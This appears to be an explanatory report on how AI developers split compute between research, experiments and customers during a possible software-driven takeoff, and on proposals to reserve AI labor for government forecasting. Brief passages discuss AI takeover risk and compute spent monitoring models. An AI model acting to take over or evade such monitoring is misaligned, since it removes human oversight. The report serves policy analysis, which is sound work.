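# Competing claims on AI labor and compute during rapid automation of AI research

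## What AI labor and compute are, and why they would be scarce

AI systems run on specialised chips. Chip time used for one task is unavailable for others, so whoever owns or rents a large block of chips has to choose what runs on it. A frontier developer, meaning a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that trains the most capable models, can use its chips to run AI systems that do research on building better AI, to test the resulting ideas, or to serve paying customers. It can also run AI systems as forecasters and policy analysts for a government that has to decide how to respond to advances in AI.

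If AI systems come to do most AI research, progress could become very fast just when governments most need good advice. The same chips would be needed for both the research and the advice. The dispute over competing claims on AI labor is about whether developers and governments would use scarce chips for advice in such a period, whether they should, and what could make them do so.

Compute is the computing capacity of AI chips over a period, so a thousand chips for a day provide the same amount of compute as one chip for a thousand days. Developers use compute to train models, to run trained models (inference compute), and to test research ideas, including through trial training runs (experiment compute). AI labor is the work that AI systems do in place of people, and its quantity depends on how much inference compute is used and how efficiently the model uses it. Strategic analysis is forecasting,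 threat assessment, policy design and the comparison of options, done to inform decisions by companies, governments or the public.

### From chips to running agents

An example with invented numbers shows how much labor chips can supply. Suppose a developer has 10,000 spare chips, and each generates 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second with the developer's best model. An agent is a running copy of the model that works through a task step by step. If each agent uses 100 tokens a second, each chip can run ten agents, and all the chips together can run 100,000. Agents can work all 168 hours of the week, while an employee works 40, so these agents supply as many hours as 420,000 full-time staff. The value of those hours depends on how good the model is.

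Now suppose engineers find a way to run the same model with half the computation. The block can then run 200,000 agents without any new chips.

At the example's original efficiency, a trial training run that occupies 1,000 chips for a day takes up chips that could have run 10,000 agents. If the developer gives 100 chips, one percent of the block, to a government's analysts, the government gets 1,000 agents and the developer has 1,000 fewer AI researchers. That is a large staff for any government office, and a real loss to a company that believes its rivals are not giving up chips too.

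### How a software-driven takeoff would work

A software-driven takeoff is very fast AI progress that comes from better algorithms found by AI researchers, with the stock of chips roughly fixed. It works as a loop:

1. The developer puts its best model to work on AI research. The model's copies write code, run experiments and, as they improve, choose which ideas to try.
2. Some of the ideas succeed. Each success is what Anthropic has sometimes called a "compute multiplier", an improvement that gets more capability out of the same amount of computation.
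3. The developer trains its next model with the new multipliers, on the chips it already has, and gets a result that would otherwise have needed a larger stock.
4. The new model is a better researcher than the old one. Some of the multipliers also make models cheaper to run, so the same chips hold more copies.
5. The developer returns to the first step with more and better AI labor, and the next round takes less time.

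Some factors slow this feedback loop. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and assesses their risks, estimated how much. She starts from "effective compute", the product of training compute and all the compute multipliers found so far. Its growth rate is therefore the sum of the growth rates of chips and software. If the two used to contribute equally, and chips keep growing at the old rate, then overall progress doubles only when software progress triples. If software used to contribute two thirds, software progress has to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's own range is about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because of doubts about the size and cause of the speed-up that METR has measured at Anthropic.

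The other brake is experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests take chips. Cotra uses a standard economic formula in which labor and experiment compute matter equally:

rate of software progress ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old path, doubling the pace of software progress takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so labor must keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress would take ten times the old research labor, but she calls this very uncertain.

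The same formula shows why more efficient models would not end the shortage of chips. If a developer has a fixed stock of chips, the formula says it should use half to run AI researchers and half to run their experiments, however efficient the models become. A tenfold rise in efficiency gives the developer ten times the AI labor and about 3.2 times the software progress, but it still needs as many chips for experiments as before. Removing one percent of the chips from each use would immediately slow software progress by one percent. The real weights surely differ from one half each, which would change the best split. But as long as experiments matter at all, the developer's chips would not fall idle at any level of efficiency.

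A developer can buy more chips, but getting them can take years. Engineers can use a better algorithm on every chip the company has once they have tested it, whereas new chips must come from factories that take years to build and then need space in data centres with enough electricity. In a takeoff that lasts months, most of the chips ordered at the start would arrive after it was over. Developers are meanwhile securing as much compute as they can. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to rent chips and servers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. That is nearly 13 years of the company's sales at the pace of early 2026.

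Falling prices show how quickly efficiency can improve. The research firm Morningstar estimates, as Hürriyet Daily News also reports, that the price of having AI process a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of quality fell 97 percent between the end of 2024 and late 2026. Some of that fall must reflect price competition rather than greater efficiency. The fall also applies to a level of quality that AI had already reached, while the AI labor in demand during a takeoff would be the newest.

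None of this guarantees a takeoff. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, acknowledges that even full automation of AI research might only sustain the present trend, since each advance takes more effort than the last. Data could also run short, and gains on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work. If the loop overcomes these limits, though, the time for decisions shrinks quickly. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (the initials stand for recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop) imagines two years of progress taking one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. Continued forever, those periods would add up to two years, so something would have to interrupt the series, though nobody knows at what point.

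### How far automation has gone

AI research needs engineering, which is writing code for experiments and training runs, and research taste, which is judging which experiments are worth running. IFP finds clear evidence that AI is improving fast at engineering, but less clear evidence for taste. The evidence for taste includes a project in which Anthropic's models spent five to seven days proposing and testing their own hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. They improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23 percent. However, this was a single project, and the models had a score to aim for.

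In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure is for August, up from close to nothing earlier in the year. It is based on Anthropic's own ratings, and humans still supervise the work. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 and describes its progress as "strong" (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

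Claude could lead a quarter of Anthropic's research without speeding up the whole, if that quarter was the easy part or if waiting for experiments set the pace. Until the autumn of 2026, there was little evidence of a faster pace. In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated the speed-up at less than a factor of two. As of that month, Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into one index of model ability, saw no recent speed-up.

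METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, changed many people's minds. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at the company, with access to internal test scores, records of training compute and staff. A post by the blogger thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces the main conclusions. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. On Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch's index, the estimate was 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Its best guess, with wide uncertainty, was that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80 percent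 of the current speed-up. Most of that contribution came from AI assisting human researchers, and a smaller part came from fully autonomous work.

METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training compute and experiment compute, and saw none likely to stop further progress within twelve months. Its view of them changed several times during the visit, and it has little confidence in the finding. This uncertainty matters because, of the constraints that slow progress in Cotra's calculation, experiment compute has the largest effect.

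The public has to take METR's word for the factor of two, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and used it on most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". That is a fair reason, but a skeptic quoted in Mother Jones's *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much". Critics also point out that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to models and free use of them.

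Other doubts concern how progress is measured. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast by comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord has a more specific complaint, which 80,000 Hours calls the strongest it has seen. One of the models in the series, Mythos, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump. With that jump accounted for, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left in. That is probably right, and it means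 that outsiders cannot settle the argument.

*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* offers at least a partial explanation for the disagreement with Epoch's index. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and more long tasks that a model does on its own, while progress in mathematics drives more of Epoch's. Todd would watch Anthropic's index more closely because coding skill starts the loop. The models included also differ. METR's estimate includes recent models that Anthropic has not released, and thezvi concedes that without them one could still see a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The case for acceleration is therefore strongest for the models that outsiders cannot test.

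Staff impressions add little evidence about the size of the speed-up. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model sped up their own work around twelve times. Cotra notes that this fits her estimate of ten well, but the agreement may be luck, since her model is rough and the polls are poor. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents gave them little thought and because an individual's speed-up is not the same as the company's. METR (2026) had already objected in May to an earlier Anthropic survey, citing its small sample, the framing of its questions and past research on how badly people judge their own speed-up.

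According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where the company sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as the plausible cause. METR's private rerun of the August numbers gave 1.97, according to 80,000 Hours. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. 80,000 Hours reports that a later filing declares it crossed, based partly on what the company expects from its next models.

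A speed-up of between 1.4 and 2 times at one company, on checkable tasks, over one year, fits most of this evidence. One year is too short to call the speed-up sustained, and it is some way from a takeoff, because people still direct the research and Anthropic's stock of chips is still growing. Measurement may not get easier. On 20 November METR published a further study, this time of public models, titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

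### Five views of what to do

People who take the possibility of a takeoff seriously disagree about what it means for strategic analysis. Some want developers or governments to set aside a reserve, an amount or share of compute or AI labor fixed in advance, for analysis in the public interest. Others expect analysis to be so cheap compared with AI research that anyone who wants it will be able to buy it. A third group thinks the shortage will be of people, because officials can read, judge and act on only so much, however many agents are writing for them. Others would give alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, priority for any compute that a developer spends on safety. Still others would slow automated AI research, a policy that its advocates call pacing.

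## How developers divide compute today and in scenarios of rapid takeoff

The loss from reserving chips depends on how they would otherwise be used. Developers publish little about how they use their chips, but investor documents, press reports and the stock-market filings of three developers give a rough picture of the present. A few forecasts and economic models are attempts to describe a takeoff.

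### What companies spend compute on now

OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $1.8 billion on inference. Epoch AI derived these figures from press reports on documents that OpenAI had shown investors. The reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, but the research figure was only one year's portion of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch guessed that this meant two years and doubled the figure. It then combined training and research because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates them.

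Epoch then estimated how much of the $5 billion paid for final training runs, which directly produced the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the likely number of chips (40,000 to 100,000) by the likely length of the run (90 to 165 days) and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For the other models, it estimated how many operations training took and converted that into a cost. The total came to about $500 million, a tenth of the research and development budget. The rest went to experiments at various scales, basic research, synthetic data (training material generated by models) and other research work.

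The investor documents date from September 2024, so their figures include a forecast for the last quarter of that year. They probably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, and they don't break down the $4.5 billion that did not go to final runs.

Final runs also account for a small share of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to publish their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the cost of the companies' released models from the number of operations in training, the speed that chips reach in practice and the rental price. Final runs came to 22.6 percent of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI.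 The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about one family of video models, and without that family it drops to about 12 percent. Denain and Wu note that these shares measure dollars rather than computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

For 2025 and 2026 the picture is more mixed:

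| Developer and period | Research and development | Serving users | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion, plus up to $0.6 billion for free access | at least 66% |
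| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

OpenAI's 2025 figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which puts the company's cloud bill at $16.3 billion. That bill implied that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.64 million Nvidia H100s at the end of the year. To check this total, Epoch converted OpenAI's disclosed electrical capacity into chips, using Nvidia's sales mix, and got 1.74 million. The even split between research and serving users has no such check and rests on press reports. Epoch's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending also rests on press reports, and it derives the inference figure from a reported 40 percent profit margin on $4.5 billion of sales.

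Anthropic's figures for 2026 are firmer because they come from the prospectus for its share sale. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) also reports that its compute and infrastructure bill was $8.95 billion for the half-year, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. The split in the table is partly an estimate from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The bill has kept growing, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

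None of these budgets separates compute for the AI systems that do research from compute for the experiments they run. In Anthropic's accounts, both fall under research and development, along with training and staff use of Claude. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" but does not disclose how it decides the split. It has told investors that customers consistently want more than it can supply, so moving chips into research means giving up sales.

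### The AI 2027 forecast

A division by use therefore has to come from a forecast. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, drew one up to accompany AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. It follows a "leading AI company", modelled on OpenAI, whose compute grows from an average of 250,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 15 million in the last quarter of 2027. Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess. The shares of the company's compute are:

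| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 27% | 22% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 22% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving outside users | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
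| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% |

Training keeps its 40 percent share of compute until 2027, when the company stops large runs that build a model from scratch and spends almost all its training compute on improving its existing model. That training uses synthetic data, so the share of compute spent on generating the data peaks in early 2027. The share that serves outside users falls by more than half because the company delays releasing its best models and uses them for its own research. The amount of compute serving outside users still grows, from 75,000 H100-equivalents to about two million.

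Monitoring means using cheaper models to check the main models' output. Dean's stated rule for its share of compute is to add the shares for outside users and AI researchers and divide by twenty. That gives about 1 percent for late 2027, not the 4 percent in the table, so that row is doubtful. Alignment work gets 3 percent of the company's internal compute from 2026 on, down from 5 percent in 2024.

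Dean expects the company to spend only 5 to 10 percent of its compute on running AI researchers and almost six times as much on their experiments by the end. In Dean's table the researchers' share is 6 percent, which runs 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second in the last quarter, though the summary gives a figure of about a million copies. Dean does not expect the share to rise further, because the company would then have plenty of researchers and too little compute for their experiments.

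Compute spending has exceeded Dean's forecast of $30 billion for the leading company in 2026. OpenAI's president has testified to a figure of $50 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Dean's forecast that outside users would take 30 percent of compute in 2025 was too low for OpenAI, where inference took about half. The forecast of 28 percent for 2026 is close to Anthropic's figures for the first half of the year, when paying customers took at most 27 percent and free access up to 7 percent more.

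The starting point of 4 percent is more doubtful. Dean assigns 40 percent of OpenAI's 2024 compute to training runs and 4 percent to experiments, whereas Epoch estimates that the final runs of released models took only about 7 percent of the year's compute bill. Dean's category may include unreleased models, so the two figures are not exactly comparable. Still, experiments probably took far more than 4 percent, in which case the rise to 35 percent would be much smaller than the table suggests.

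Dean's table has no line for strategic analysis, and neither do the formal takeoff models that describe their use of compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, divide a company's compute into training, inference and research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, spreads a fixed stock of inference compute entirely over AI research tasks. The models' omission is weak evidence about what companies would do, because the models are meant to show how fast research could go, and analysis for governments would not speed it up. Dean's omission means a little more because the table was meant to describe a whole budget, but a government that bought forecasts through an ordinary subscription would be counted under outside users.

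### Moving chips until the returns are equal

These models rely on the standard economic rule that the owner of a scarce input moves it between uses until the last unit earns the same in each. For example, if 100 more chips for experiments would speed up a developer's research by 0.2 percent, and taking them from its AI researchers would slow it by 0.1 percent, the developer moves them. As it moves more chips, each further experiment helps less and each lost researcher hurts more, until another move would gain nothing. The rule also applies to compute for serving customers, once the developer has put a value on the revenue and on the research.

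Tadepalli assumes that the developer divides its inference compute and staff to get the most research from them, as a profit-seeking company would. Whitfill and Wu assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and research compute for a given amount of research. Dean uses no equation but reasons the same way when explaining why the share for AI researchers stops at 6 percent.

Companies cannot follow the rule perfectly. Some of the compute that runs OpenAI's and Anthropic's models belongs to cloud companies that sell access to those models, and Epoch AI notes that the developers may be unable to redirect it to research. Contracts with customers also commit some chips to serving them, and some chips are much better at one job than another. The rule is a better guide to a company's choices over several months than over a week.

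### The production function

How the developer divides its chips between AI researchers and their experiments depends on how well one can stand in for the other. Economists usually describe this with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function. Whitfill and Wu use this form:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is effective research effort. K is experiment compute, which Whitfill and Wu call research compute. L is labor, meaning human researchers plus as many AI researchers as the inference compute can run. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much experiments matter relative to labor. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily a company swaps compute for labor or labor for compute. If researchers become 10 percent more expensive relative to chips, a company with σ = 2 will use about 20 percent more compute per researcher, and a company with σ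 = ½ only about 5 percent more. At σ = 1 the function becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which is Cotra's square-root formula when γ = ½.

Take γ = ½, start with one unit each of experiment compute and labor, and let only the labor grow:

| AI labor | Research effort if σ = 2 | Research effort if σ = 1 | Research effort if σ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
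| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 |

With σ = 2, a hundred times the labor yields thirty times the research effort, because the extra researchers make up for scarce experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run. With σ = ½, even unlimited labor only doubles the effort, because the researchers have more ideas than they can test.

The elasticity σ also determines how the developer should divide its chips as models need less compute to run. Suppose it splits them evenly at first, and then the number of AI researchers each chip can run rises a hundredfold. For γ = ½, the best ratio of experiment chips to researcher chips is the efficiency gain raised to the power 1 − σ. With σ = 2, the developer should put 99 percent of its chips into running researchers. With σ = 1, it should keep the even split. With σ = ½, it should put 9 percent into researchers and 91 percent into experiments,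 because even that smaller share runs more researchers than the experiments can keep busy.

Dean forecasts that AI researchers' share of the chips used to run them and their experiments will fall from 30 percent at the start of 2027 to about 15 percent at the end. When σ is below 1, the formula gives a falling share as models need less compute to run, so the forecast implicitly treats experiments as hard to replace.

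### Estimates of substitutability

Earlier economists often assumed a value for σ. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) set it to 1 between compute and scientists, then tried the more general CES form as a check. Other studies left out experiments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that the most detailed study of the returns to software research, by Erdil and colleagues in 2024, counts only cognitive labor, although experiments probably matter a good deal too.

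Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ at AI companies. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, giving 27 observations, each one company in one year. For each they estimated the staff, the average wage, the research compute and the rental price of chips. If companies choose the cheapest mix, then:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant

The slope of that line gives an estimate for σ of 2.58, which would make labor and compute easy substitutes. Computing had become far cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies had shifted heavily towards it.

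A test on a small model may reveal little about a model a thousand times larger, so useful experiments may need more compute as models grow. To account for this, Whitfill and Wu then replaced K with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its biggest models. This number is research compute divided by training compute, times a constant for how well small tests predict large ones. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more experiments.

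The data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the low estimate most. It makes the number of large experiments the same for every company in every year, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the low estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. It also puts nearly the same quantity on both sides of the equation once training compute is added as a control. The high estimate is weak because adding training compute to the equation changed the answer completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

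The disagreement matters because σ decides whether a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips can sustain itself. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the rate of software improvement is:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. φ determines whether proportional improvements get harder to find as algorithms improve (below 1) or easier (above 1), and λ, at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. With σ above 1, progress explodes if φ + λ exceeds 1, which Whitfill and Wu find possible on existing evidence. With σ below 1, experiments cap research effort, so progress explodes only if φ exceeds 1. If φ exceeded 1, human researchers could have set off an explosion without any AI labor, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

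Dean's allocation implies a σ below 1, which casts doubt on the AI 2027 forecast. In the table, the pace of AI research rises from 4 times the ordinary rate in early 2027 to 2,000 times by the end of the year, while experiment compute grows only about fivefold. With σ below 1, that speedup is possible only if each experiment becomes vastly more informative, for instance because AI researchers learn to predict the behaviour of large models from tiny ones. Whitfill and Wu's constant for extrapolation would then change, and the shortage of experiments would ease. A takeoff could also run for a while before it hit the cap. But the forecast depends on experiments becoming this much more informative, and nobody has shown that they will.

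Two studies from the autumn of 2026 find that a takeoff is a close call, but they don't settle the dispute about experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be strengthening. Tadepalli gets a takeoff in 49 percent of simulated cases. The uncertainty comes mostly from how fast the compute needed to run models falls, since AI must both master more research tasks and do them with less compute. Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61 measures only how far extra work on some research tasks can make up for missing work on others. The model leaves out experiment compute, so its result doesn't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop a takeoff.

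METR's visit to Anthropic is the closest thing to direct evidence, but METR had little confidence in its finding that experiment compute would not stop progress within a year. For a takeoff, an elasticity of substitution between labor and compute (σ) somewhat below 1 seems the most reasonable guess, because AI labor would be many times more plentiful than ever before and the best ideas for saving on experiments would already be in use. For today's smaller increases in labor, σ could easily be 1 or higher.

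### What a reserve would displace

Agents that write forecasts need only inference compute, and the developer in Dean's scenario already runs hundreds of thousands of agents. Lending some of them to a government would still slow the developer's research, even though one more AI researcher adds very little. If a chip runs ten agents, the allocation rule implies that the ten together add as much as an experiment on the same chip would. Otherwise the developer would already have switched the chip to experiments.

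With σ = ½ and a hundredfold gain in efficiency, a developer with 10,000 chips uses about 9,090 for experiments and 910 for AI researchers. If a government takes 100 chips, all from the researchers, the developer loses 11 percent of its AI labor but only 1.1 percent of its research effort. If they all come from experiments, research effort falls by 1.0 percent. Research effort falls least, also by about 1 percent, when about 91 chips come from experiments and 9 from researchers. So when experiments are hard to replace, the developer supplies chips for a reserve of analysts mainly by giving up experiments, even though the analysts run no experiments.

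If labor and experiments were easy substitutes, losing one percent of the research chips would still reduce research effort by one percent, but the developer would give up AI researchers instead. This percentage reduction does not depend on σ. The time it would add to a takeoff depends on the size of the reduction, how long the takeoff lasts, and how much the researchers duplicate each other's work.

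On Dean's figures for the end of 2027, one percent of the company's compute would be 150,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run about 100,000 agents on the same terms as the AI researchers, or about 3 percent of the company's experiments. As models come to need less compute to run, a reserve defined as a number of agents would need fewer chips, while a reserve defined as a share of chips would supply more agents and continue to displace the same share of the developer's research.

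This reasoning fails where the developer cannot switch chips between running AI researchers and running experiments. Dean expects most of the AI researchers to run on specialised inference chips. If those chips are bad at experiments, the developer may have more of them than its research can use, and a reserve would then displace surplus researchers or paying customers rather than experiments. A government that wants analysis with the least disruption to the developer would do best to ask for those chips.

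## The case for setting aside AI labor for forecasting and strategy

Reserving one percent of a developer's research chips for forecasting and strategy would reduce its research effort by about one percent. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how valuable the analysis is. Since January 2024, a small group of researchers has argued that it would be very valuable. They draw on one another's work (Lukas Finnveden, for example, credits Carl Shulman with many of his ideas), so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

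### How the argument developed

In *Project ideas* (January 2024), Finnveden doubted that better AI systems would help to answer hard questions about AI in time, although this hope is a common reason for putting those questions off. AI systems learn best where they get good feedback. Someone developing a dangerous technology soon finds out whether it works, while someone advising on how to handle it may not know for years whether the advice was good. So AI could become good at creating a danger before it became good at analysing it. Among other things, Finnveden suggested a non-partisan government agency that would use the most capable AI systems to advise on policy. His example was the Congressional Budget Office, which Congress set up in the 1970s partly to rely less on the president's budget officials.

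*Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), an interview published that July, makes a longer case. Shulman, a researcher known for his detailed scenarios of advanced AI, expects AI to make excellent forecasting and social science possible eventually. He worries that governments will have to make decisions about AI before then, when AI systems may not be good enough to help and officials may have no way of knowing whether to trust them. For example, an official who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI has good reason to be suspicious if it recommends a rule that suits OpenAI.

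Finnveden returned to the subject in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (August 2024). Forethought is a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, and "epistemics" here means how people and institutions find out what is true. Finnveden separates using AI for "understanding", such as forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, from using it for "building", such as coding, AI research, biological research and robotics. People who build technology can usually test it, model it precisely and split the work into specialised parts, while people trying to understand the world have to combine messy evidence from many fields and correct more often for political bias. Finnveden grants exceptions but thinks the differences are large enough that developers might be able to improve one kind of ability ahead of the other. He suspects, without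 being confident, that it would be good to improve understanding first, because new technologies can cause accidents or be misused.

Finnveden then imagined two futures for the projects that build the most capable models. In one, they work continuously on making their models strong forecasters and strategic analysts, and they share those abilities with other important institutions. In the other, they use their models almost entirely for other work, such as technical research. He finds both futures easy to imagine and takes this as a hint that people's choices could decide between them, though he admits that he may find them easy to imagine only because he knows too little. Dean's forecast for AI 2027, which has no line for strategic analysis, looks much more like the second future.

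In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* extended the argument from the risks of AI itself to all the decisions that a sudden burst of technology would force on governments. The same month, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that once AI does most research and development, how fast any application improves will depend more and more on how much compute it gets. They therefore list "shape the allocation of compute" among their strategies for speeding up useful tools, along with collecting training data, building software around existing models and removing obstacles to adoption. In April 2026, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden asked in Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* what would hold such tools back once AI could do most of the work of building them.

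### The argument in five steps

Put together, these texts suggest the following argument for a reserve:

1. Fast AI progress will force people to make decisions that are hard to reverse.
2. Better analysis would improve some of those decisions.
3. The analysis has to be ready before people make the decisions.
4. Nobody will supply enough of it unprompted.
5. So developers and governments should plan now to set aside a share of AI labor for it.

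This is a reconstruction. The researchers broadly share the first four steps, but the fifth goes further than any of them.

### Decisions that are hard to reverse

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine all the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 being made in the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project would have gone from its launch to the bombing of Hiroshima in three months, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that American leaders would have taken a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

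People would not speed up along with progress. If everything sped up equally, history would run the same way, only faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration to a century of ordinary progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Some decisions made in such a hurry would be very hard to undo. A group that used AI to seize control of a country would probably also control the later AI systems that might otherwise have helped remove it. Early rules can also last a long time. The last major international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect countries to negotiate new agreements soon, before most officials have thought about what a takeoff would mean for industry in space.

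This case depends on a takeoff that may never come. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that much of the preparation would waste little if it proved unnecessary, and that it will be too late to prepare once a takeoff is visibly underway. Their reply is stronger for training officials or changing the rules on what software they may use than for reserving chips, because a developer loses research for as long as the chips are set aside.

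A reserve that started only when a takeoff began would avoid most of this loss, because it would take no chips if the takeoff never came. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a "trigger point" for the start of a takeoff, such as the moment when AI has automated half the labor of machine learning researchers. They want the trigger to help decision-makers recognise that something serious is happening, but a government could also use it to start a reserve. Someone would have to define the trigger carefully. For example, Anthropic's figure for the research work that Claude "leads" doesn't measure what share of researchers' labor AI has automated.

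### Whether better analysis would change them

Finnveden attributes most of the risk of an AI takeover to what he calls "unforced errors". Hardly anyone powerful wants AI systems to seize control, so he thinks a takeover would probably happen because people underestimated the danger. He says his estimate of the risk would fall by more than half if he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. The estimate is his personal judgement, but it shows how much weight he puts on the quality of advice.

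Shulman's evidence is the COVID-19 pandemic, which he says did more than $10 trillion of damage. He told 80,000 Hours how good AI advisers could have helped at each stage:

- Before the outbreak, they could have shown governments that it was worth spending hundreds of billions of dollars over a decade to prevent a pandemic.
- In Wuhan, they could have advised local officials to report the first cases, and given them cover for doing so.
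- In the United States, they could have warned the country's leaders that the public health agency was blocking other laboratories' tests while its own test was faulty.
- During vaccine development, they could have made the case for spending ten times as much on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for vaccines in advance.
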